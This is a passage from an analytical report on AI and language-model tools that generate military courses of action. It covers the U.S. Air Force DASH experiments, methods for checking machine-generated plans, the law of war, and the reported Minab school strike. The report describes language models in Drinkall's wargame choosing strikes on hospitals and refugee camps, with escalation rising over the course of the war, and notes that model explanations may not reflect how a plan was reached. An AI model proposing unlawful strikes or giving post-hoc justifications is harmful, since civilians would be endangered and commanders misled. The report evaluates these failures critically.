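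There is little other naval evidence. Vannevar Labs' *Deploying Agentic AI at Talisman Sabre 25* (2025) reports that the company's agents modelled threats, simulated responses and recommended a course of action during an exercise in northern Australia, where the company supported a U.S. Navy office for information warfare. This is the seller's own account. Rear Adm. BryerJoyner has said that the fleet's maritime operations centers use AI to generate courses of action, but that statement doesn't establish whether language models write them.

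Chinese AI companies have also been developing products for decision-making and combat simulation, and some have sold to parts of the Chinese military, according to a report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project quoted in Defense One. The quoted passage doesn't name any products, so it is evidence of demand but doesn't show how well any system plans.

### How a fluent plan goes wrong

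A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which does not guarantee that the facts it states are true. If most ports in its training text have a fuel berth, it may write that a particular port has one. One remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a research programme of the U.S. Air Force and MIT, describes a tool that drafts plans for cyber defence teams from the teams' own documents. Users can edit the draft and accept or reject each proposed change.

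Retrieval helps only if the documents are current and the model reports them correctly, so every important number should link to its source and date. Accepting or rejecting changes covers only the text in the draft, so to catch omissions such as the missing risk assessments, the staff need a separate list of what every plan must contain.

A plan can use correct facts and still be impossible to carry out. Suppose a model generates a plan for a frigate to leave at 06:00 and reach a strait 300 nautical miles away by 18:00. At 18 knots the trip takes nearly 17 hours, an error that a simple program would detect. If the model then raises the speed to 25 knots, the ship arrives on time but burns roughly twice as much fuel and may have too little left to patrol. A program would have to check fuel as well as speed and distance to detect this problem.

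Even the example in COA-GPT's prompt contained such errors. It used an order that was not on the list of permitted orders and gave an aviation unit an order that carried an infantry unit's identification number. People presumably wrote that example, so careful reading is not a reliable way to prevent these errors. Software can instead check every order against the lists of permitted orders and available units.

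In Air Force experiments comparing human and machine planners, some of the machines' plans were not viable, and Breaking Defense (2025) noted that subtle errors take more expertise to catch. In later tests, none of six AI tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

### Options that differ only in name

In Scale AI's *Securing America's Decision Advantage Agentic Warfare*, the company promises a "planning multiverse". A language model can certainly write many plans, but several may be the same plan in different words. In an invented example, a staff asks for three ways to get a tanker through a strait:

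| Option | Frigate | Patrol aircraft | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel Shield | Stays beside the tanker | Searches ahead | 06:00 |
| Open Passage | Stays beside the tanker | Searches ahead | 07:00 |
| Far Lantern | Waits at the far end | Searches ahead | 06:00 |

The model could describe Steel Shield as deterrence and Open Passage as reassurance to shipping, but they are the same plan carried out an hour apart. Far Lantern differs more because it moves the frigate. All three plans depend on the aircraft, so if fog grounds it, the commander has no tested alternative.

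COA-GPT's prompt required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five doctrinal tests. But the request that Goecks and Waytowich printed asks for a single course of action. Unless the earlier drafts were still in the conversation, the model had to explain how a plan differed from others that were not in its input.

Software can compare the orders themselves instead. In the tanker example, it would find that Steel Shield and Open Passage give both units the same tasks. The comparison should treat identical ships as interchangeable, because swapping two of them changes two orders without changing the plan. A staff can also ask for a plan that works without the most important unit, in this case the aircraft. The model may find that no such plan exists, which the commander would also want to know.

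### Different answers and unreliable explanations

The same prompt can produce a different plan each time because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model recommends escorting a tanker in 70 per cent of its answers and waiting for a second frigate in the other 30. An officer who asks once will see one confident recommendation, but asking five times gives an 83 per cent chance of seeing both. The staff can take the split as a sign that the choice may be close or that the prompt left something out, but not as a measure of either plan's odds of success.

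Engineers can remove most of this variation by making the software always pick the most likely token. This makes the answer repeatable but no more accurate, and the officer no longer sees that the model could easily have recommended something else. Small changes to the prompt's wording may still change the plan.

The model's explanation can also be misleading, because it is itself generated text and not a record of how the model arrived at the plan. In COA-GPT's template, for example, the summary, which includes reasons why the plan is feasible, comes before the orders to the units, so a model that follows the template writes the justification before the plan.

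The test suggested by the bug in COA-Bench, changing a fact to see whether the plan changes, also works on explanations. If the model's stated reason for choosing the northern route is a submarine in the south, the staff can delete the submarine and ask again several times. If the model still recommends the northern route just as often, the submarine was probably not the deciding factor. There may be another good reason to go north, but the commander should hear it.

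Another proposed remedy is to change the model. Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes WarClaw, a tool from the company Edgerunner AI, which former operators trained on military tasks. It is part of a trend towards smaller models that give users more control, partly because researchers have found that agents built from well-known general models behave in unpredictable and dangerous ways. Specialised training could reduce mistakes in terminology and procedure, but it cannot supply current facts such as how much fuel a frigate has, so the tool would still need current data and separate checks.

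### Dividing the work among several programs

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose giving the language model a smaller job. The authors, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, match a method to each part of planning:

| Part of planning | Method |
|---|---|
| Extracting tasks and purpose from written orders | Language model |
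| Marking out the area and its main features | Fixed rules |
| Estimating where unseen enemy units are | Model trained on enemy doctrine |
| Testing plans | Wargame that uses trained models |
| Comparing plans | Estimated success, losses and reliability |

The main advantage is that officers can check the work between stages. If the language model misreads the orders, an officer can correct the list of tasks before any program uses it to build a plan. Park and colleagues think mission analysis needs the highest precision of any stage, since a mistake there affects everything that follows. In the 2024 version of COA-GPT, one model turned the mission directly into orders for every unit. Thunderforge seems closer to the South Korean design because it has separate simulation software.

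Park and colleagues report no experiment, and some of their proposals look weak. They write that current AI can generate all possible courses of action, but the Swedish problem, with only ten platoons, had about 289 billion. They also propose testing friendly plans against the enemy's most likely course of action, a method that gave the wrong answer for the frigate passing the disputed islands. If engineers train the wargame on plans that experts and doctrine already favour, it may also underrate an unusual plan that would work.

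Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, tackle a similar task without a language model. Their program learns by trial and error but can act only through a planning language defined by its designers, which makes its plans easier to interpret. They tested it in a version of StarCraft II with sea and undersea units, using a simplified model that ran about 10,000 times faster than real time. A planning language prevents orders it cannot express, but these include any useful ones its designers forgot.

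A navy would have to rebuild parts of the South Korean design, which estimates unseen enemy positions using land doctrine, such as placing command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills. Ships are less tied to particular locations, so a similar model's estimates at sea would probably be much less certain.

The map's way of marking enemy units would transfer well, however. It uses solid lines for units that someone has observed and dashed lines for those that the software has inferred. If a plan sends the only available frigate after a dashed ship, the commander can see that nobody has found that ship and order a search first.

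## The DASH experiments: human and machine planners compared

COA-GPT, the U.S. Army's language-model planner, competed against one human expert in a computer game. The U.S. Air Force has compared planning software with teams of military staff in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It ran three experiments in 2025 and continued the series in 2026. One of the problems was how to protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

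Most of the human planners were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each experiment in 2025 covered one of those 13 decisions.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the pattern the experiments share. Battle managers first work through a simulated operation with their usual tools while software companies watch. Over the two-week event, the companies write programs to help with the decision, and the battle managers try them in similar scenarios. The Air Force doesn't name the companies or explain their methods, so it's impossible to tell from the results whether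 language models did better than, say, optimisation programs.

### DASH-1: deciding what to do about a contact

In April 2025, four companies and a military coding team wrote software for the first experiment. When the force detected something, the software had to work out which responses were possible, permissible and desirable, including rescue and resupply as well as attack. American and Canadian battle managers took part.

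The published results come from an official press release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the experiment, said average decision time fell seven-fold when people used the software. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Part of the increase in valid solutions came from responding to more problems, since the software produced less than 1.5 times as many valid solutions per problem as people did.

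The battle managers always worked without the software first, so they had already practised on a similar scenario when they received it. That practice may explain some of the improvement. In tests of the display built after the Vincennes shootdown, researchers avoided this problem by varying the order. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but the DASH design can't separate the effect of practice from that of the software.

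### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

The second experiment, in July 2025, covered choosing a weapon for a target, the job SYCOIEA does for a warship. Six companies and a military team took part. The options included aircraft, Navy destroyers and Army missile defence batteries. The software gave the battle managers a ranked list of options, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

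Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that leads DASH, said that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. It was 120 times faster at delivering a full set of plans. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop the software was "sixteen-fold faster", and one battle manager remembered the unaided task taking 10 minutes. Nobody has publicly explained the differences. None of the three ratios clearly includes the time a person needs to read the plans and choose one, which is what matters to a commander.

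Officials also described the quality of the plans differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Claude told reporters that subtle errors made some of the machine plans not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that assigns a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky is cloudy.

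Both statements can be true, since human staff make mistakes too. But at the same error rate, a planner that generates more options also produces more faulty ones, and the Department of War also reported that the software generated 30 times as many options as human teams. If a team writes 10 options and 3 are faulty, software with the same error rate would write 300, of which 90 would be faulty.

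Many of those errors may have the same cause. For one company's software, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. One mistake was therefore behind at least two-thirds of its invalid recommendations. This is good news for the developer, who can remove most of the errors with one repair. It is a trap for an officer, who may see five options that rely on the same sensor and take their agreement as confirmation. (The 90 per cent is also a prediction that somebody made after seeing the errors, and a new scenario could expose another mistake.)

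Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosts DASH, told DefenseScoop that some experiments produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force hadn't given the software any weather variables. A person would have thought about the weather without being told to. The software should therefore show officers which kinds of data it had, and display "no weather data" next to any recommendation made without them.

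Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the exercise made him think of space and naval assets as options, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Software can suggest a destroyer to a planner who would not have thought of one, but that planner is poorly equipped to notice if the ship carries the wrong missiles.

### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

The third experiment, in September 2025, tested the generation of complete courses of action. Where DASH-2 asked which weapon to use, DASH-3 also asked for everything needed to support it, such as refuelling, reconnaissance and routes. Six companies and a military team supplied software, and the human planners came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists some of the tasks:

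- planning an airstrike
- rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base
- gathering intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal
- protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), another official release, reported the results in January 2026. Human staff typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Ohlund called the machines "up to 90% faster", although cutting 19 minutes to one would save about 95 per cent.

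It is unclear whether the staff produced one plan or several in the 19 minutes. If they produced one, they averaged a viable plan about every 40 minutes, and if they produced three, about every 13. Either way, the best software was much faster and produced much better plans.

Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. That is encouraging, but a plan can fail without invented content, as one that relied on an infrared weapon in cloud would. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Nguyen may have used one of the weaker tools, or the judges may have called a plan viable when it still needed work.

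### Why the gap may be smaller in practice

The 97 per cent is the score of the best of seven tools, while the 48 per cent is for human staff in general. Picking the top score exaggerates how good a tool is, as it did with the 1,000 simulated plans. If every tool's true rate of viable plans were 90 per cent and the judges looked at 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 97 per cent by luck alone. The Air Force hasn't published the other scores, so a buyer can't tell how a typical tool performed.

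That kind of luck can't explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48, but the conditions may explain part of it. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and given them one hour to solve problems that spanned the work of several services. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare equipment. Before the experiment, people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which contained the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. People forgot or misremembered it under pressure, but Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

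This advantage matters at sea, where a crisis also overloads people with new information. But the airmen had never handled a drifting ship, so they are a weak benchmark for a naval staff, which would recognise more of the problem and could score much higher than 48 per cent.

The data were unfamiliar too. Performance figures are classified, and getting new software approved for classified networks can take months, so the organisers used unclassified approximations. Battle managers who knew a missile's actual range from experience had to look up a stand-in figure instead, a handicap the software did not share because it had no such experience.

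According to Ohlund, the company with the best tool had first put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something its algorithm could use. The published times don't appear to include this preparation. If it took six hours and the software then saved 18 minutes on each problem, it would take 20 problems to make up the time. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat part of the preparation whenever a report arrived in a new format. The human planners might also have done better with the tidied spreadsheets.

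The organisers judged the plans themselves. They have less reason than a vendor to overrate the software, but they do want the experiments to lead to purchases. They have not said publicly what made a plan viable or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. There appears to be no full public report giving the number of plans, every tool's score and the reasons for each rejection.

Organisers introduced weather into the test only by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This made the experiment a limited check on whether developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described after DASH-2.

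Ohlund acknowledged that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management. If each step took 19 minutes, the sequence would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would shorten it by about 7 per cent. The reduction would be larger if planning were the slowest step, but the Air Force has not published times for the others.

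### Joining the steps together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions from the 2025 experiments in a larger one called MASH, which put "Multi-" in front of the earlier name. One program recommended what to do about a contact, a second chose the weapon or other means, and a third built the course of action around that choice. The programs could come from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

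In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier. With the software, they finished five or six in the same time. As in DASH-1, the team had practised in between. The Air Force published no viability rate, and in July Ohlund was still describing "initial trends" to DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

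A viability rate matters more when each program uses the previous one's output, because errors accumulate. If each of the three programs is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right 91 per cent of the time. That falls to 73 per cent if each is right 90 per cent of the time. The last program could also write a plan that is excellent in every other respect for striking something the first had wrongly marked for attack. An officer checking the result should therefore start with the first program's output, before checking fuel and timing.

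The Air Force ran another DASH experiment in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered the official announcement in September. The announcement contained no figures for speed or viability, but some of the design was better suited to testing software. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario, which could reveal whether a tool withdraws an option that a new order has just forbidden. Developers and battle managers could also see measurements of each run as it happened.

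Officials concluded that battle managers face the same mental challenges in every domain. That may be true of sorting data and setting priorities under pressure, but plans fail for different reasons at sea because of the weather and the long transits.

### Finding three faulty plans in a hundred

If 97 per cent of plans are viable, about three in every 100 are faulty, and the faulty ones are not marked. If a careful check takes two minutes per plan, checking all 100 takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. In DASH-2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at the same rate would take 200 hours.

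A commander who needs only one plan can avoid most of this work. An officer checks the top plan on the list and moves to the next only if the first is faulty. If faults are spread randomly across the plans, the first plan passes 97 per cent of the time. Generating the plans takes a minute and checking one takes two, so even with a proper check the software would still be much faster than 19 minutes.

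But the faulty plans may not be randomly distributed in the software's ranking. A plan that ignores cloud can seem more efficient than a sound one because it leaves out a second aircraft with a different sensor. If the software favors plans that use fewer resources, the three faulty plans could be the top three. The viability rate among the top few plans is therefore more useful than the rate for all 100, but the Air Force has published only an overall figure.

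Checking a random sample saves time, but it works well only when faults are common. The table shows the chance that a sample from 100 plans includes at least one faulty plan, assuming the officer recognises every fault in the plans checked:

| Plans checked | Time needed | If 3 are faulty | If 30 are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 27% | 98% |
| 30 | 1 hour | 66% | Over 99% |
| 63 | 2 hours 6 minutes | 95% | Over 99% |
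| 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 100% | 100% |

Checking a sample of ten plans would almost certainly reveal errors in software like the DASH-2 tool whose plans were valid 70 per cent of the time. It would usually find none in the best DASH-3 tool. Sampling is a sensible way to decide whether to trust a tool for the day, but the commander's chosen plan always needs its own check, because a sample without errors doesn't show that a plan outside it is valid.

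A program can check the fuel, arrival times and sensors in every plan. If it caught two of the three faulty plans and rejected no good ones, one of the remaining 98 would be faulty.

The checking program should use its own data source where possible. If the planner and the checker both use the same out-of-date fuel report, both will approve a voyage that the ship can't complete. The checker also needs a third result besides pass and fail. Without weather data, it should report that it couldn't check the sensor, because a blank space or a green mark would hide the same gap that caused trouble in DASH-2.

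The simplest remedy is for the software to show fewer plans. An officer can check five in ten minutes. If each plan has a 97 per cent chance of being viable, there is an 86 per cent chance that all five are. In the 19 minutes that human staff needed in DASH-3, an officer could spend one minute generating plans and 18 checking nine of them. The software can still search thousands of plans internally, as long as the few it shows really differ.

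How many plans a staff can check depends on the problem. A ship drifting at 1.5 knots moves less than half a nautical mile in 18 minutes, so a staff planning its rescue can usually use the time saved to check plans. A crew facing a supersonic missile has to check its plans before the missile appears.

Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps create the options, from one "on the loop", who receives options the computer has already sorted and makes the final decision. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he said the research was moving toward the second. Staff on the loop have more time to check a plan but know less about how it was made, so a check may take four minutes instead of two.

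### What a naval trial would have to add

Lt. Col. Corey Ellsworth, who works on integration for the DASH team, told Henley that the software in MASH was "directly translatable" to the Navy. A navy could test this claim with its own watch officers and headquarters planners, using its ships' actual speeds, fuel and weapons. Such a test would probably require a classified network, which the DASH experiments did not use so that companies and allies could take part more easily.

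The trial should compare staff alone, software alone and staff using the software. All three need the same time limit and the same cleaned data, and the order in which they are tested should vary so that practice doesn't favour the software. Timing should start when the problem arrives and end when the commander decides, so that it includes preparing inputs and checking plans.

A naval scenario also has to last longer. At 18 knots, a frigate covers only 18 nautical miles in a one-hour problem, so the harm from a poor decision may not appear before the exercise ends. The organisers could simulate the following three days and count a plan as a failure if the frigate runs out of fuel on the second day. They should supply sea state and visibility as data, then cut the satellite link and check whether the software displays a warning that its data on ship positions is going out of date.

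Naval officers from outside the project should judge the plans, against criteria they have agreed beforehand. They shouldn't know who or what wrote each plan, so all the plans need the same format and style. The published results should cover every tool and separate minor faults from those that would lose a ship. The judges would need about 200 independent plans from each group to distinguish reliably between 80 and 90 per cent viability. Twenty plans for the same drifting ship are not independent, so the test would need many scenarios.

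Finally, the organisers should plant known faults in some of the machine plans, such as a tug that can't arrive in time, and count how many the staff catch. Suppose 97 per cent of the software's plans are viable, and the staff catch 90 per cent of the faults in a list of five plans but only half in a list of 100, because they are tired or hurried. A plan picked at random from those that pass would be faulty about 0.3 per cent of the time with the short list and about 1.5 per cent of the time, or five times as often, with the long one.

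## Civilian harm, law and escalation in machine-generated options

A plan can be viable and still be unlawful. Naval doctrine requires a plan to be acceptable as well as viable, which includes being lawful and staying within any limits on civilian casualties. The published results of the Air Force's DASH experiments cover speed and viability but not civilian harm. When software estimates the consequences of a strike, it has to include the information a commander needs to judge whether the strike is lawful. The commander can't delegate that judgement to the software, because the law of war places obligations on people rather than programs.

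### What the law requires of an attack

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, picks out three duties that bear on computer-generated plans:

- Distinction: attackers may direct operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage.
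- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Precautions: people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible, in their choice of weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

(Drinkall prints the definition of a military objective as part of Article 48, but it comes from Article 52.) These rules apply when a warship fires at a target on land. When a ship fires at another ship, the Protocol leaves in place the separate law of naval warfare, which imposes similar duties.

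The law of war has no "dual-use" category, although officers often use the term for a port that serves both container ships and warships. According to the U.S. Defense Department's legal manual, such an object either is a military objective or is not. If the port meets both conditions in the definition of a military objective, a commander may attack it but must still weigh the harm to the people who work there or depend on it.

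### Why proportionality cannot be one score

Suppose a program values the destruction of a naval fuel pier at 30 units and expects the strike to kill 12 civilians. If it counts each death as 2 units, the harm is 24 and the strike passes, but at 3 units per death the harm is 36 and the strike fails. The treaty contains no formula for weighing deaths against military advantage, so the verdict depends on a value that somebody chose, as it did for the drifting ship.

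The military advantage is just as uncertain. If the warships that use the pier sailed yesterday, destroying it might be worth only 10 units, and the strike would fail the test at either rate.

An expected number of deaths also does not show when people are at risk. Imagine that the pier is next to a ferry terminal, where a ferry with 200 people aboard is docked for one hour in every 20 and nobody is present the rest of the time. If a strike would kill everyone on a docked ferry, the expected toll of a strike at a random time is 10. A strike on a village fuel store that would kill 10 people at any hour has the same expected toll. But at the pier, an officer can reduce the toll to almost nothing by checking the ferry timetable and choosing an hour when no ferry is docked, and the duty to take precautions requires somebody to make that check.

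That duty requires planners to compare options, so testing each one separately isn't enough. If a strike by day would kill 12 people and a strike by night would kill 2, with the same military result, both might pass a proportionality test, but the planner still has to choose the night strike if it is feasible.

A program shouldn't treat distinction as one term in a weighted total, because a large enough military advantage would then outweigh the penalty for hitting a hospital. The law forbids attacking an ordinary working hospital however large the military advantage, so the program should remove such hospitals from the target list before it calculates anything.

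The U.S. military uses the number of civilian deaths a strike is expected to cause, called the non-combatant casualty value, to determine who must approve the strike, not whether it is lawful. A strike with a value above a set threshold needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. According to research that Drinkall cites, the threshold was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and reportedly 35 for strikes in Afghan cities in 2008. Because the threshold applies to one strike at a time, ten strikes with a value of 25 each could kill 250 people without needing that approval. A program that has learned to avoid delays might well propose ten such strikes.

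### Ninety simulated wars

Drinkall tested what language models choose when unlawful targets are among the options. In the simulation, Oceana attacks its neighbour Eastland with missiles, aircraft and an amphibious landing. Four other countries, including Eastland's distant partner Paxon and a mediator called Nemoris, must decide how to respond. The same language model plays all six countries.

The war lasts 14 days. Each day, every country may send messages and choose up to three actions from a catalogue of 30. The model then writes a summary of the consequences, which everyone reads the next morning. Half the actions are strikes: five on military targets such as a naval vessel, five on dual-use targets such as a port, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The catalogue describes the effects of the civilian strikes, so a model couldn't choose one by mistake.

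Drinkall ran the war 30 times with each of three models, whose makers all had U.S. defence contracts:

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 5–9 | 15.3% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
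| Days with a civilian strike, days 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The models chose far fewer civilian strikes than random selection would. Six countries with three actions a day can take 252 actions in a run, and picking them at random would produce about 43 civilian strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose fewer than four. This should not reassure a commander much, because one strike on a hospital is enough to make a plan unlawful.

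Dividing the civilian strikes by the runs that had any, using the first two rows of the table, gives about five per run for every model. So the models differed a lot in how often a run included civilian strikes, but very little in how many such a run had. Retaliation may explain this, since a model inclined to strike back was facing five copies of itself. A real opponent might respond more mildly or more harshly.

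The statistical evidence for a difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is strong. GPT-4o's place between them is less certain, and Gemini's civilian strikes all come from five runs. All three models now have successors, so a navy can't use the ranking to choose a model today. The more lasting result is that models that look interchangeable can differ about fourfold in how often they propose unlawful targets.

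### Escalation, and how much of it came from the prompt

In all three models, civilian strikes became more common as the war went on. Average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike also rose, from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall's test of the first trend seems to count each day as a separate observation. Days in the same run aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies, but the direction is the same in all three models.

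A navy that tests only a planner's opening plans may miss civilian targeting that begins later. Gemini-2.5 chose no civilian target in the first four days of any run, so a trial limited to those days would have found none. Other benchmarks do stop early. Mavi and colleagues (2025), whose work Drinkall reviews, gave models unlawful orders and counted how often they refused. A buyer would want to know about both behaviours, because a model that refuses an order to bomb a hospital may still suggest bombing one on the twelfth day of a war.

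The prompt encouraged escalation, so it is hard to say how much of it came from the models. Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the catalogue with strikes may have made the models more aggressive. The country profiles, which the models read every day, probably did too. In these profiles, Oceana is ready to escalate and inclined to see diplomacy as stalling, and the mediator will be "largely ignored as violence intensifies". The models also had to explain their choices in fewer than 30 words, which left little room to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

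The obvious check would be to run the same war with neutral profiles and fewer strikes in the catalogue, but Drinkall changed only the name of the region. Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes when the prompt set the war in the Middle East than when it set the same war in the South China Sea. There is no legal reason for the difference. This is a warning sign more than a finding, because there were only ten runs per region and no clear regional effect on civilian strikes. A staff could easily repeat the test by changing a place name in its own prompt and comparing the plans.

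Drinkall adapted the simulation from Rivera and colleagues (2024), who used eight countries, scored how far each model escalated and also found differences between models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame. Drinkall reports that the models differed from the experts in how aggressive their choices were and how readily they suggested using autonomous weapons. Drinkall's own study had no human players, so nobody can tell whether a staff college class given the same catalogue and profiles would have bombed the refugee camp less often.

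People may escalate too. Emery (2021), also cited by Drinkall, suggests that abstract computer-assisted wargames produce more escalation because they hide the harm to people. If so, the format may be part of the problem, and a real planning tool that presents a strike as one line in a menu could make both the officer and the model more likely to escalate.

A staff can test whether the history of a crisis makes its planning model generate harsher options. On day 12, for example, it can brief the model on the current situation without mentioning the previous 11 days of strikes and threats, and see whether the options are milder than those generated with the full history.

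### What the benchmark's casualty figures leave out

The expected deaths in Drinkall's study come from a database of real attacks. For each kind of target, Drinkall averaged the three deadliest recent events from a keyword search. The hospital figure of 210 is the average of 60, 100 and 471, so one event accounts for most of it. The paper is also inconsistent about the civilian targets. One table includes an airport and puts a refugee camp at 86 deaths, while the appendix replaces the airport with a school and puts the camp at 64. Drinkall describes the figures as useful only for comparing models, which seems right.

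The average can also mislead. A model that orders one strike with 100 expected deaths scores 100. If it adds nine strikes with 10 expected deaths each, its score falls to 19 while the total number of expected deaths rises to 190.

The largest omission is that military targets have no casualty figure. Proportionality is mainly about civilians who die in attacks on military targets, such as workers in a weapons factory or families living beside an airbase. The benchmark therefore shows how often a model picks a target that the catalogue labels as civilian, but it can't show what happens when the label is wrong.

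### The strike on a school in Minab

Press reports say that the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was wrongly labeled. Missiles hit it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a toll of 156, including 120 children, and ranks the attack among the deadliest U.S. attacks on civilians since the Vincennes shootdown.

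In the war on Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that compares strike assets for a chosen target. Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that, according to senior officials, the system identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons. O'Connor writes that U.S. and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours.

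The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Satellite images suggest that a precision strike on the compound also hit the school, possibly because of outdated targeting information, according to Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026). That information would have had to be very old, because a March analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

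A U.S. database still listed the school as a military building, and Maven took over that label without anyone verifying it, according to media reports summarised in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this account is correct, some of the software was working as a safeguard and people overrode it.

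Other sources blame people alone. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers working only from the old data had little reason to question the military label. Comparing old and new satellite photographs would have revealed the new walls and entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. David Petraeus, a retired U.S. general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

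These statements don't rule out over-reliance on AI, one of the causes O'Connor lists from press reports citing U.S. officials. A person can make the final decision by approving a recommendation without checking it. Everyone involved also has an interest in who is blamed. Drinkall borrows the term "agency laundering" for people who distance themselves from a suspect act by blaming an algorithm, and a company can likewise blame the person who approved the recommendation.

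The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, which O'Connor wrote on 26 November were still unreleased. Two officials said in March that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the results in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had concluded that old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed. The reports agree well on the outdated intelligence, but Maven's role has not been established.

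Air Force Times cites often-quoted Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. These figures measure how well software recognises things in images, so they don't help much in explaining the reported failure at Minab. Even a perfect image recogniser would have made no difference there if nobody gave it a recent photograph.

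### Speed, and the case for better tools

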